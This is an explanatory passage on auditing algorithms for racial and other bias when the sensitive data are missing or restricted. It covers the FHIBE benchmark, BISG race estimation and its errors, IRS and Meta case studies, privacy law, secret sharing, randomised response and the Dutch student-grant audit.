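*Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) reports that residents of Illinois, California, Washington and Texas could not take part in the image collection. The datasheet gives no reason, but legal risk is a plausible one, since Illinois, Texas and Washington have biometric privacy laws and California has a broad general privacy law. Sony discarded 5,855 images, a fifth of those it collected, because of problems with consent or copyright forms. If similar errors had gone unnoticed for 1,981 Illinois residents, damages for negligence could have reached almost $2 million. Consent requirements may therefore have excluded people who were willing to consent.

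Sony used the benchmark to test existing models and found biases in many of them. Across seven of the eight computer-vision tasks, such as finding a face in a picture, models tended to do best on people who were younger, lighter-skinned or of Asian ancestry, and worst on people who were older, darker-skinned or of African ancestry. But the pattern varied between models. One face detector did best on a group of women with African ancestry, while another did worst on a group of men with African ancestry. Sony also tested BLIP-2, an older model that answers questions about pictures. When asked what crime a person had committed, it gave toxic answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry.

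The detailed labels also helped explain some of the gaps. Three face-verification models, which check whether two pictures show the same person, were less accurate for people who use "she". Xiang and colleagues traced this to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group. A developer could therefore make the model less sensitive to hair instead of collecting more women's faces. In another test, models detected darker-skinned people more accurately in FHIBE, but lighter-skinned people more accurately in FACET, a dataset whose labels are based on annotators' perceptions of the subjects. One of these models showed no significant difference by skin tone on FHIBE images in which most of the body was visible. An auditor with only skin-tone labels could have drawn opposite conclusions from the two datasets.

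### What volunteers cost and what they cannot show

Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 images and about $450,000 more for quality checks, legal services and a data platform. The total was about $74 per published image, or $383 per person pictured, excluding the time of the 25 staff on the project. A large company can afford this for a benchmark that others can reuse, but it would be far too expensive for training sets with hundreds of millions of images.

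Paying volunteers also attracted fraud. Vendors offered more for hard-to-recruit groups, such as older people, which gave others a reason to submit strangers' photographs. Sony removed 3,848 suspicious images. It then searched online by hand for a random 400 of the remaining 2,017 people and found photographs of 14, which suggests that about 3.5% of the rest were also doubtful. Stricter identity checks would catch more fraud but would require Sony to collect more personal data.

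The volunteers in FHIBE's photographs stand closer to the camera and nearer the centre of the frame than people in web images, and many models scored better on FHIBE as a result. A developer should therefore not assume that a model's error rates on FHIBE will also apply to a security camera in a dark street. Dividing the images by age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone also leaves small groups, with a median of nine images across 1,234 groups.

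When someone withdraws, Sony removes their images, replaces them with similar ones if it can, and tells users to delete the old version. It cannot undo results that researchers have already published. Scores from before and after a withdrawal may differ slightly because the test has changed.

The terms of use limit FHIBE's value more. Developers may not train models on it, except to detect or reduce bias, and may not use it to evaluate tools for law enforcement or certain high-risk uses in work, education and immigration. These limits protect the volunteers from uses they might object to, but also rule out using FHIBE to test police face recognition, where a false match can lead to an arrest.

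A benchmark built from volunteers' data does not replace an audit of real decisions. A lender could pay people who don't want a loan to share their financial records and ethnic origin, then run its model on them. It would learn how the model scores those volunteers, but its applicants might have different incomes and debts.

### State privacy laws and self-tests

In some places a volunteer's consent may not be enough. Virginia's privacy law, which many other states have copied, lets companies process sensitive data if people agree. The Maryland General Assembly's *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act of 2024* is stricter. It took effect in October 2025 but does not apply to processing before April 2026, according to CCIA's *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act Summary* (2024). The law firm Davis+Gilbert explains that companies may not collect, process or share sensitive data unless strictly necessary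 to provide a product or service the consumer requested. Under the act, sensitive data include race, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or an adult's age.

Maryland's law and the EU's AI Act both use the words "strictly necessary", but Maryland requires the data to be necessary for the product, while the AI Act requires them to be necessary for dealing with bias. A dating app can introduce people without knowing their race, so asking users about race for an audit appears to fail the Maryland test even if every user agrees.

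Maryland exempts a company's "self-testing to prevent or mitigate unlawful discrimination" from its rule against using personal data in ways that unlawfully discriminate. *The Old Line State Does Something New on Privacy*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, traces that rule to a federal privacy bill that Congress never passed. Read literally, the exemption does not apply to Maryland's separate ban on collecting sensitive data.

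The exemption for self-tests is useful even if companies cannot collect sensitive data, because tests for sex bias require none. This weakens the argument a company could make that the legislature would hardly exempt self-tests and then forbid the data they need. The company might do better to rely on another provision, which preserves its ability to use data internally to "identify and repair technical errors", though a racial gap in a dating app's recommendations may not count as a technical error.

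The act also requires companies to assess profiling that carries a foreseeable risk of unlawful disparate impact, and the assessment must cover each algorithm they use. A company may therefore have to assess the risk of racial disparities without being allowed to ask people their race.

The act reduces the number of audits affected by the conflict because it exempts financial institutions covered by federal privacy law and data that employers use about job applicants and staff. The conflict matters more for dating apps, online shops and rental sites. These companies could work with outside researchers, since the act also exempts data used in research under the federal rules on human subjects. A company that runs the test itself takes a smaller risk than it would in Illinois. The state's consumer protection division is mainly responsible for enforcement, and for violations up to April 2027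 it may give a company at least 60 days to fix the problem.

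## Estimating the missing attribute from names, addresses and other data

An organisation that is not allowed to ask people their race, or that asks and gets too few answers, can try to estimate it from data it already has. This is fairly easy in the United States, because the Census Bureau publishes the racial make-up of surnames and neighbourhoods. Health researchers led by Marc Elliott combined the two in 2008 and 2009 to study patients whose records did not state their race. Their method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), has become the standard.

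The CFPB used BISG in its case against Ally Bank, which ended in a $98 million settlement over car loans to minority borrowers (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019, *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*). In 2015 staff of a Republican-led House committee called the bureau's analysis "junk science". The critics had some evidence, since two studies of mortgage data had found that estimated race tends to exaggerate gaps between groups. Later research explained why and showed that estimates can also hide a gap.

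### How BISG works

BISG starts with the surname. The census table gives the share of people with each common surname who are white, black, Hispanic, Asian and so on, and the auditor treats these shares as the probabilities for anyone with that name. The auditor then adjusts the probabilities for where the person lives, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new information. In the form that *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) gives, the calculation is:

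P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all races).

P(place | race) is the share of all Americans of that race who live in the neighbourhood. An auditor can replace it with the group's share of the neighbourhood divided by its share of the country, because the neighbourhood's total population is the same for every group and cancels out. If a group is twice as common there as nationally, its weight doubles.

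For example, an applicant might live in a census tract in Autauga County, Alabama. The tract's adult population is 86% white, 10% black, 2% Hispanic and 1% Asian or Pacific Islander, according to *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018). The surname shares below are invented, and the national shares are rounded.

| | People with the surname | Tract | US adults | Surname × tract ÷ US | Probability |
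|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 45% | 86% | 67% | 0.578 | 57.6% |
| Black | 50% | 10% | 12% | 0.417 | 41.6% |
| Hispanic | 3% | 2% | 14% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 2% | 1% | 5% | 0.004 | 0.4% |

Based on the surname alone, the applicant is slightly more likely to be black than white, but adding the address makes the applicant more likely to be white. If the tract were instead 60% black and 30% white, the same surname would give a probability of about 92% that the applicant is black.

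Multiplying the probabilities for surname and place assumes that the two are unrelated among people of the same race, which is often false. For example, Vietnamese and Indian Americans belong to the same census group but tend to have different surnames and live in different places. According to *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025), the statisticians Greengard and Gelman analysed the resulting error and proposed using state voter files, which show how often each surname occurs in each place.

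Other researchers have added more data, commonly first names. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) trains a model on the surnames in the census table to handle those the table omits. This can improve the estimates for only a minority of people, because the table already covers the surnames of about 90% of voters.

### How labelling errors can hide a gap

Suppose the lender with 1,000 applicants estimates who belongs to group B. It correctly labels half of group B and wrongly puts 10% of group A in group B. For now, assume these errors are unrelated to who gets a loan.

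| | Really in group A | Really in group B | Approved | Measured approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled A | 720 | 100 | 472 | 58% |
| Labelled B | 80 | 100 | 88 | 49% |

The measured ratio is 0.85, so the lender passes the four-fifths test, although the true ratio is 0.67. Each labelled group is a mixture of the two real ones, which pulls their approval rates together:

measured gap = true gap × (share of those labelled A who are really in A + share of those labelled B who are really in B − 1).

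Here 88% of the people labelled A and 56% of those labelled B have the right label, so the measured gap is about 9 percentage points, or 43% of the true gap of 20.

The lender could still describe its estimates as 82% accurate, since 820 of the 1,000 labels are right. But labelling everyone A would be 80% accurate and would reveal nothing about group B. The audit depends on what share of the people labelled B really belong to that group, and this share tends to be low for small groups even when few members of the majority are mislabelled.

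If the lender knew its error rates, it could divide the measured gap by 0.43 to recover the true gap. It could estimate those rates by asking a sample of applicants which group they belong to and comparing their answers with the estimates. The correction works only if the errors are unrelated to the loan decisions, which is usually not the case when the estimates come from names and addresses.

### How errors can exaggerate a gap

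In the earlier example with two postcodes, the lender approves 64% of each group in the North and 32% of each group in the South. Group A makes up 700 of the 750 applicants in the North, and group B makes up 150 of the 250 in the South. An auditor who knows only these population figures might label everyone in the North as A and everyone in the South as B.

The audit would then show approval rates of 64% and 32%, a ratio of 0.50, which makes the lender look worse than it is. The auditor counts the 50 members of group B in the North, who do relatively well, towards group A's rate, and the 100 members of group A in the South, who do badly, towards group B's. If these people had been labelled correctly, their results would have narrowed the gap.

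Chen and colleagues give the extreme example of a lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. One race makes up 70% of the rich neighbourhood and 30% of the poor one, and everyone else belongs to a second race. The true gap in approval rates between the races is 40 percentage points, but assigning everyone the majority race of their neighbourhood gives a gap of 100 points.

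Chen and colleagues call this a thresholded estimate, because the auditor labels only people whose probability passes a threshold, such as 50% or 80%, and ignores everyone else. *ℓBISG* (2026) derives a similar error for the simpler rule of assigning each person their most likely race. Chen and colleagues propose a weighted estimate instead, which splits each person between the groups. An applicant from the North counts as 93% of a member of group A and 7% of a member of group B, while one from the South counts as 40% and 60%.

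In the lender's case the weighted estimate is exactly right, because the lender treats both groups alike within each postcode. The lender could instead favour group A within each postcode while approving the same total number of people in each postcode as before. In the North it would approve 460 applicants from group A and 20 from group B, and in the South 40 from each group. The auditor's data, and therefore both estimates, would stay the same.

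| | Group A | Group B | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rates if the lender treats neighbours alike | 60% | 40% | 20 |
| True rates if it favours group A among neighbours | 62.5% | 30% | 32.5 |
| Thresholded estimate in both cases | 64% | 32% | 32 |
| Weighted estimate in both cases | 60% | 40% | 20 |

The weighted estimate now misses more than a third of the gap because it doesn't capture differences between people who have the same probability of belonging to group B. The thresholded estimate is almost right, but only because two errors happen to cancel.

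Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which recorded the applicants' race. The public data contain no surnames, so they estimated race from the census tract alone and compared the results with the recorded race. The thresholded estimates exaggerated the gaps in approval rates between white applicants and black or Hispanic ones, and the weighted estimates understated them. In most places, white applicants were approved more often than their black or Hispanic neighbours, the pattern that a weighted estimate misses.

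Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants the auditor had to leave out from 6.5% to 63%, and it increased the exaggeration. For Asian applicants, who more often live in mixed areas, the thresholded estimates could err in either direction. Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that a low threshold is best, because the errors may not cancel out in another data set. An auditor who can choose the threshold after seeing the results can choose, within limits, how large a gap to report.

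### The range of gaps that fit the data

Kallus, Mao and Zhou studied what an auditor can know for certain from two data sets, one with names, addresses and loan decisions, and another, such as the census, with names, addresses and race. Nobody has a data set with both race and the decisions. They proved that, except under unrealistically strong conditions, several different racial gaps in loan decisions fit the two data sets equally well, so no formula can identify the right one. They therefore recommend reporting the whole range of possible gaps.

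The range can be very wide. An auditor knows from the lender's postcodes that 480 of the 750 northern applicants and 80 of the 250 southern ones got loans. Those approved could include anywhere from none to all of the 50 northerners in group B, and from none to 80 of the 150 southerners in group B. Group B's approval rate could therefore be as low as 0%, with group A's at 70%, or as high as 65%, with group A's at 54%, so the auditor cannot tell which group had the higher rate.

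Better proxies narrow the range. Suppose surnames and addresses together divide the same applicants into a set of 790, with 10 members of group B, and a set of 210, with 190. If the lender approved 472 people from the first set and 88 from the second, group B's approval rate must be between 34% and 49%, and the gap between the groups must be 8.75 to 27.5 percentage points. Group B did worse, but the ratio of the two groups' approval rates could be anything from 0.55 to 0.85, so the auditor could not say whether the lender passes the four-fifths test.

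Assumptions can also narrow the range, though an auditor usually cannot test them without the missing labels. BIRDiE, a recent family of methods developed by McCartan and colleagues, relies on the assumption that surname has no effect on the outcome among people of the same race and neighbourhood. Under that assumption, if neighbours with different surnames have different approval rates, the auditor can attribute the difference to race.

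Marriage is one reason to doubt this. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) points out that when a woman takes her husband's name, her surname indicates his race instead of hers. The resulting error in a group's measured rate is the product of three quantities:

- the share of the group who have a married surname typical of another race;
- how much less likely the method is to assign these women to their own race;
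- how much their outcomes differ from those of other women of their race.

If the figures were 10%, 60 percentage points and 20 percentage points, the error would be 0.1 × 0.6 × 20, or 1.2 points. This is small compared with the lender's 20-point gap, but it would be larger in groups whose women often marry men of another race and take their names. According to the paper, the error should persist under BIRDiE, because women who marry into another race may differ in income or education from others of their race.

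Estimates also work badly for small groups. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) examined health records in which data on patients' race arrived late, and filled the gaps with estimates from first names, surnames and addresses. The estimates often made health conditions look more common among minority patients than they were. For patients whose race was "Other", the method scored 34 out of 100, worse than the 50 expected from random guessing.

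### Tax audits by an agency that holds no race data

Estimates can still support a firm conclusion when the gap is large and the auditor reports a range. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not ask taxpayers their race, and it selects returns to audit without that information. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the IRS nevertheless audits black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

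Researchers, including two Treasury economists, had access to 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly from 2014, according to the Star Tribune's *Black Americans are much more likely to face tax audits, study finds*. They used first names, surnames and addresses to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was black, then calculated the racial gap in audit rates in two ways.

The weighted estimate of the gap in audit rates is too low if black taxpayers face more audits than other people with the same estimated probability of being black. The other estimate comes from fitting a straight line to audit rates against that probability and extending the line to 0% and 100%. It is too high if, within each race, people with a higher estimated probability of being black face more audits. If both conditions hold, the true gap lies between the two estimates.

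The weighted estimate of the lender's gap is 20 points. Group B makes up 7% of applicants in the North, where the approval rate is 64%, and 60% in the South, where it is 32%. A straight line fitted to these figures gives approval rates of 68% for an imaginary postcode with only group A and 8% for one with only group B, a gap of 60 points. When the lender favours group A among neighbours, the true gap is 32.5 points, which lies between the two estimates.

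Procedurally Taxing's *Racial Disparities in IRS Audits* reported a much narrower range for the tax study, from 0.81 to 1.24 percentage points in the 2023 version. Elzayn and colleagues also checked their two conditions by matching taxpayers in North Carolina to the voter file. North Carolina records race when people register to vote, but most American states do not, as *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026) notes. The check is reassuring, though the conditions might hold in North Carolina and fail elsewhere.

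An important cause of the gap was how the IRS audited people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers. Elzayn and colleagues simulated other ways of choosing which claimants to audit. Choosing the returns with the most underreported tax did not lead to higher audit rates for black taxpayers, while focusing on wrongly claimed credits or trying to avoid audits that found nothing did. The study used estimated race to find a fault that the agency could correct without using race to decide whom to audit. In May 2023 the IRS commissioner told the Senate that the agency's own initial research supported the finding.

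### Meta's system for housing advertisements

Meta, which owns Facebook, has used estimated race to change what its users see. In 2022 the US government alleged that Meta's algorithms discriminated in deciding who saw housing advertisements. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, Meta settled the case by paying the maximum penalty of $115,054, dropping one of its advertising tools and building a Variance Reduction System. Austin (2023), in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, explains that Meta launched the system for housing advertisements in January 2023 and voluntarily extended it to job and credit advertisements that October.

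The system compares the people who see an advertisement with the people who were eligible to see it, given the advertiser's choices. To calculate the "variance", it finds the difference between each group's shares of the two audiences, adds up the differences and halves the total. Suppose the eligible audience is 60% white, 20% black, 15% Hispanic and 5% other, but these groups account for 70%, 12%, 13% and 5% of the advertisement's views. The differences are 10, 8, 2 and 0 points, so the variance is 10%. Meta would have to move a tenth of the views to other groups to match the eligible audience.

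Advertisers compete for each view in an automatic auction. When the variance is high, Meta's system raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for particular users to bring the audience closer to the target. The part that adjusts the bids does not receive anyone's race.

Meta knows most users' gender because they state it, but estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes using BISG with a 50% threshold. Meta adds random noise to the group totals to make it harder to work out any one person's estimated race. Guidehouse, the consultancy that reviewed the system under the settlement, states in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) that Meta keeps neither reported nor estimated race in its user database.

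The settlement set targets for the share of housing advertisements with a low variance. For advertisements with more than 1,000 views, Guidehouse confirmed these results from May to August 2024:

| | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of at most 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance of at most 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance of at most 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance of at most 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

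Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied, so it could catch arithmetic mistakes but could hardly check the totals themselves. Its tests on artificial data showed that the results changed with the BISG threshold. It accepted the 50% threshold because other organisations use it, but that is weak evidence that the threshold suits Facebook's users.

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system from outside, without relying on BISG. They again used North Carolina's voter file. Meta reports the region where people see an ad but not their race, so the researchers built audiences with black voters from some regions and white voters from others. They could then tell a viewer's recorded race from the region.

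The test used 36 pairs of identical advertisements, with one of each pair declared as a housing advertisement to switch the system on. Half of the pairs were used to measure variance by race and half by gender. For race, the variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the system and below 10% in all 18 with it.

The researchers had to estimate the eligible audience from the average results of the advertisements that used the system, which makes those results look closer to the target. But they got nearly the same figures from the number of Facebook accounts that matched their lists, so the method probably doesn't explain the improvement. The test suggests that Meta's estimates were good enough to rebalance views between black and white users in one state, but it provides no evidence about Hispanic or Asian users.

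With the system on, advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12%. In four of six tests of a hair product advertisement, both groups saw it less. The voluntary extension to job and credit advertisements had a smaller effect. Black users accounted for about 43% of the hair product advertisement's views when the researchers declared it as housing, 55–60% when they declared it as a job or credit advertisement, and 60–65% with no declaration.

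Imana and colleagues also criticise the targets. The targets count views, so an advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would satisfy them. They also count every advertisement equally, although a few large ones get most of the views. In a sample of political advertisements, the largest 19% had 79% of the views. Meta could exempt these under the 81% target, though there is no evidence that it did. Better estimates of race would not solve either problem. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) uses these findings to argue for measuring how many different people see an advertisement and for giving independent auditors more data.

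Meta was to remain under court oversight until 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department.

### Legal limits in Britain and New York

Regulation B does not expressly forbid American lenders to estimate race, but an auditor in the EU who does so very probably needs an exception to Article 9 of the GDPR, given the CJEU's ruling in C-184/20.

In November 2024 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published the results of its audits of companies that develop or supply AI recruitment tools. Some of the tools guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity from their applications, or from their names alone. The ICO found that the companies often did this without a lawful basis and without the applicants' knowledge, and that the guesses were not accurate enough to monitor bias. It advised suppliers to ask applicants for the information instead.

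A supplier could correct the lack of notice, and it might rely on paragraph 8 of the Data Protection Act, which permits equality monitoring. It would still have to show why it needed to estimate the attribute when it could ask people directly. The accuracy problem is harder to solve, especially for the small groups whose treatment most needs checking. But the tax study shows that estimates too rough to label individuals can support a sound conclusion about groups, so the ICO's objection is weaker for an auditor who reports a range.

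New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection says in its guidance that auditors may not use inferred or imputed demographic data in the audits required by Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. Under the law, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it within the year before use, and must publish a summary. The auditor compares selection rates or scores by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If there are too few real records, the auditor may use test data but must explain where they came from.

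Relying on people's own answers avoids labelling errors but makes the audit depend on who answers the employer's questions. Missing answers and labelling errors can each hide a gap. The lender would have passed the four-fifths test with either its survey or its inaccurate labels. New York's rules require the summary to state how many people the audit left out because their sex or race was unknown, which at least warns readers, but they do not require the auditor to study a sample of those people.

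The city has also enforced the law weakly. New York's state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

### Whether guessing intrudes less than asking

Estimating race spares people an unwelcome question from a lender or an employer, and the worry about what will happen if they refuse to answer. BISG also uses information the organisation already has and tables anyone can download. Imana and colleagues question Meta's use of random noise because anyone who knows a person's surname and ZIP code can calculate the same probabilities. A probability of 58% also discloses less than a person's own answer, and an auditor can delete it as soon as the group totals are ready.

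On the other hand, people usually don't know when their race is being estimated, so they can't refuse, as they could if asked, or correct a mistake. A black woman who has taken a white husband's surname may count as white in an audit meant to detect discrimination against her. Where the surname and address are distinctive, the estimate can be almost as revealing as an answer, so a stored file of such estimates would be almost as useful to someone who wanted to discriminate.

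How intrusive an estimate is depends largely on what the organisation does with it. An auditor who calculates approval rates, publishes a range and deletes the probabilities intrudes less than a recruitment company that attaches a guessed ethnicity to each candidate's file. Telling people about the audit and letting them object or give their own answer would partly address the complaint about secrecy. Their answers would also improve the audit by showing how often the estimates are wrong. A lender could ask a few hundred applicants and estimate the attribute for the rest, provided the law lets it ask and those who answer are typical.

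## Trusted third parties and computation on hidden data

A lender that is not allowed to hold data on its applicants' ethnic origin, and doesn't want to guess it, could have a trusted third party keep the data and return only audit results. Michael Veale and Reuben Binns proposed this for machine-learning systems in 2017. According to Privacy International's *Three approaches to mitigating hidden bias in machine learning*, their third party would store the data selectively, use them to look for discrimination and help build fairness constraints into models. Veale and Binns also suggested searching for suspicious patterns without group labels, which a team in the Netherlands has since tried on a student-grant system.

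### What the third party learns

The third party might ask the lender's 1,000 applicants for their group, or it might already know. The lender sends it a list of applicants and decisions. The third party matches the two sets of records, calculates each group's approval rate, and sends back the results, 60% and 40%. The lender never learns anyone's group, so its loan officers can't misuse the information.

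But the third party now knows each person's group and whether the lender refused them. *Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018) points out that even people who trust such a body may worry about hackers. It also objects that a company would have to show the third party a model it may regard as a trade secret. That objection applies when the third party has to run or retrain the model, but to compare approval rates it needs only the decisions.

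The third party must in turn trust the lender's list. In the earlier example with two postcodes, the lender could, without knowing anyone's group, leave out half of the applicants it refused in the South, where most of group B lives. This would raise the ratio of approval rates from 0.67 to about 0.86, above the four-fifths threshold. A careful third party would therefore check the list against another record of who applied.

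### How repeated questions can identify someone

Returning only totals does not guarantee privacy. Suppose the lender asks how many of its 1,000 applicants belong to group B, and the answer is 200. It then asks about the same list without one applicant, and the answer is 199. The lender now knows that the omitted applicant belongs to group B.

A rule against releasing totals for fewer than ten people would not prevent this. Rounding to the nearest ten would usually hide the difference between 200 and 199. But the lender could keep removing people until the rounded total fell to 190, and would then know that the last person removed belongs to group B.

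The third party can limit the number of questions or add random noise to its answers. The usual standard for noise is differential privacy, under which changing one person's data can change the probability of any answer by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which noisy audits of 1,000 people were reliable at an ε of about 0.5, but an audit at 0.05 needed more than 5,000 people.

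Even if the third party adds fresh noise to each answer, it has to limit the lender's questions, because the lender could ask the same question a hundred times and average out most of the noise. The values of ε for separate answers add up, so the third party has to set a total at the start and stop answering once the lender reaches it.

### Splitting each answer between two servers

With secret sharing, no single body needs to know people's groups. Each applicant's phone records the applicant's group as a number, 1 for group B and 0 for group A, and splits it into two parts. The first part is a random number from 0 to 9,999. The phone chooses the second so that the last four digits of their sum give the original number.

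| | Applicant in group B | Applicant in group A |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to the first server | 7,316 | 4,052 |
| Sent to the second server | 2,685 | 5,948 |
| Sum | 10,001 | 10,000 |
| Last four digits | 0001 | 0000 |

For each applicant, each server receives a number that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9,999, whichever group the applicant belongs to. For the audit, the lender tells both servers which 560 applicants it approved. Each server adds up its numbers for those applicants and publishes the total. The sum of the two totals ends in 0080, so the lender approved 80 people from group B. The same calculation for all 1,000 applicants gives a sum ending in 0200, so 200 of them belong to group B.

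The result is exact, but the secrecy depends on the two servers never pooling their numbers. In the scheme that He and colleagues describe, a third party receives the answers and splits them, so people must trust it not to keep them. An applicant could also ruin the count by submitting two numbers that add up to 500, and a real system needs a way to detect this. Splitting also doesn't prevent the lender from asking about two lists that differ by one person, so the servers still have to limit its questions or add noise.

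Kilbertus and colleagues split each person's group label between the company and a regulator, so that neither can see it. The two can jointly check whether a model meets a version of the four-fifths rule, without the regulator seeing the model. They can also train a model on the hidden labels with a fairness constraint. The regulator then keeps a digital fingerprint of the certified model. If the company later refuses someone a mortgage, that person can ask for a check that the certified model would have given the same answer. This catches a company that has secretly switched models, but only if someone affected by the switch asks for the check.

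In tests on five real data sets, certifying a model took less than a second on a laptop. Training took from one minute for 512 people to almost two hours for 65,536. The best method stayed within 4% of the accuracy of a standard method that reads the labels openly. The hardest data set, on criminal defendants, had seven sensitive attributes, one of which applied to only ten people in the training data. As the constraint tightened, the model tended to give everyone the same negative prediction.

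These were simple models, and training a large neural network on hidden data would take far more computation. The privacy proof also assumes that the company and the regulator follow the agreed steps, though it allows for either trying to learn what it can from the numbers it sees. A company that holds applicants' surnames and postcodes can still guess which groups they belong to. Hiding all the data would only double the computation, according to Kilbertus and colleagues, but developers could no longer explore the data to find out what was wrong with a model.

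### Adding noise to each person's answer

With randomised response, people do not have to trust a server with their true answer. Each applicant's phone reports the applicant's true group with probability 0.75 and the other group with probability 0.25. On average, 350 applicants are reported as group B, made up of 150 of the 200 people in group B and 200 of the 800 in group A. Among the 560 approved applicants, an average of 180 are reported as group B, 60 from group B and 120 from group A.

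Taking these reports at face value would hide much of the gap. The lender approved 51% of those who reported group B and 58% of those who reported group A, a ratio of 0.88. But the auditor knows how often the phones report the wrong group and can correct for it:

estimated members of group B = (reports of group B − 0.25 × people asked) ÷ (0.75 − 0.25).

For all applicants, this gives (350 − 250) ÷ 0.5 = 200. For approved applicants, it gives (180 − 140) ÷ 0.5 = 80. The auditor has recovered the approval rate of 40% (80 ÷ 200) without knowing for certain which group anyone belongs to.

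Someone in group B is three times as likely to report group B as someone in group A is, so one report can change the odds by at most a factor of three. This privacy guarantee is called differential privacy, here with an ε of ln 3, or about 1.1. Before the survey, an applicant had a 20% chance of belonging to group B. After a report of group B, the chance is 43%, so the applicant is still more likely to belong to group A. The phone must keep its first answer, because two independent reports of group B would multiply the odds by nine.

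The cost is precision. The randomness adds a standard error of

√(people asked × 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ 0.5

to the estimated size of group B, which is 27 people for the whole list and 20 for those approved. With true labels, the 20-point gap in approval rates had a standard error of about 4 points. With randomised answers it is between 9 and 10, so the gap is barely distinguishable from chance. The lender would need roughly 6,000 applicants to regain the original precision.

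Noise distorts the result much less when a server adds it once to the total. At the same ε of 1.1, the usual method would change the count of 200 by only one or two people. This is a strong reason to combine secret sharing with a little noise on the result. Randomised response makes more sense for a service with millions of users, where the error is small relative to the number of people counted.

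### How a statistics office exposed bias in Dutch student grants

In the Netherlands, a national statistics office acted as the trusted third party. From 2012 to 2023, the education agency DUO used a scoring rule to look for students who claimed a grant for living away from home but might still live with their parents. According to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025), the rule gave students points for being young and for living near their parents, made a small adjustment for some students' registration histories, and multiplied the total by a factor for the type of education. The factor was 0.8 for university students and 1.2 for those at the lowest vocational levels.

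DUO's rule would normally give a 21-year-old who lived three kilometres from her parents a score of 52 (medium risk) if she was at university and 78 (high risk) if she was at the lowest vocational levels. DUO's staff used these risk categories when deciding whom to investigate. The rule scored more than 350,000 students and did not mention ethnic origin.

After concerns about bias, DUO asked Statistics Netherlands for figures on grant recipients' origins for five years between 2014 and 2022. The office counted how many students with each combination of education, age and distance had a non-European migration background, meaning that they or at least one parent was born outside Europe. It did the work in a secure environment, rounded the numbers to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten. Neither DUO nor the auditors received any individual student's origin.

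Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation, used these figures in its original audit, then worked with university researchers to see whether a test without group labels would have pointed to the same students. The test starts with all students in one cluster. It picks the cluster in which the risk classification varies most, splits it into two clusters of students with similar education, age and distance, and repeats this until further splits would make the clusters too small. A search for large differences will always find some by chance, so the researchers formed the clusters from 80% of the students and checked the differences on the other 20%.

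For 2014, the test covered 214,599 students and found three clusters. The researchers then used the statistics office's figures to estimate how many students in each cluster had a non-European migration background.

| Typical students | Number | High risk | Non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University, living far from parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
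| Vocational education, living near parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

If students of both backgrounds were equally likely to be high risk within each cluster, these figures imply that DUO's rule put about 28% of students with a non-European background in the high-risk categories, compared with about 18% of the others. Data for 2019, when the grant still went mainly to vocational students, showed a similar pattern in two clusters. In one, the rule classed 46% of students as high risk, and an estimated 36% had a non-European background. In the other, those shares were 17% and 14%.

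The clustering test deserves less credit than this match suggests. It grouped students by the same three traits that DUO's rule used, so it was bound to find what the scoring table already showed, that vocational students who lived near their parents had high scores. The link with migration background came from Statistics Netherlands. The test would be more useful for a complicated model with hundreds of inputs, where nobody can see which kinds of people do badly. Even then, it can only suggest where to look, and it might find no unusual cluster if a lender favoured group A among neighbours in the same postcode.

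The audit also measured which students DUO's rule flagged, but did not measure which of them it flagged wrongly. DUO knew whether a grant was justified only for the 3,179 students it had checked by hand.

In 2024 the Dutch education minister apologised on behalf of the government for indirect discrimination and announced a €61 million compensation plan. DUO had used the rule for more than ten years before stopping. Statistics Netherlands could still produce figures for 2014 a decade later, so it could probably have produced them at the time, and the main obstacle seems to have been that nobody asked for them.

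A large advantage of a statistics office over a survey is that its records cover everyone, not only those willing to answer. But the office can help only with traits it has on record. Birthplace records, for example, do not show a student's religion.

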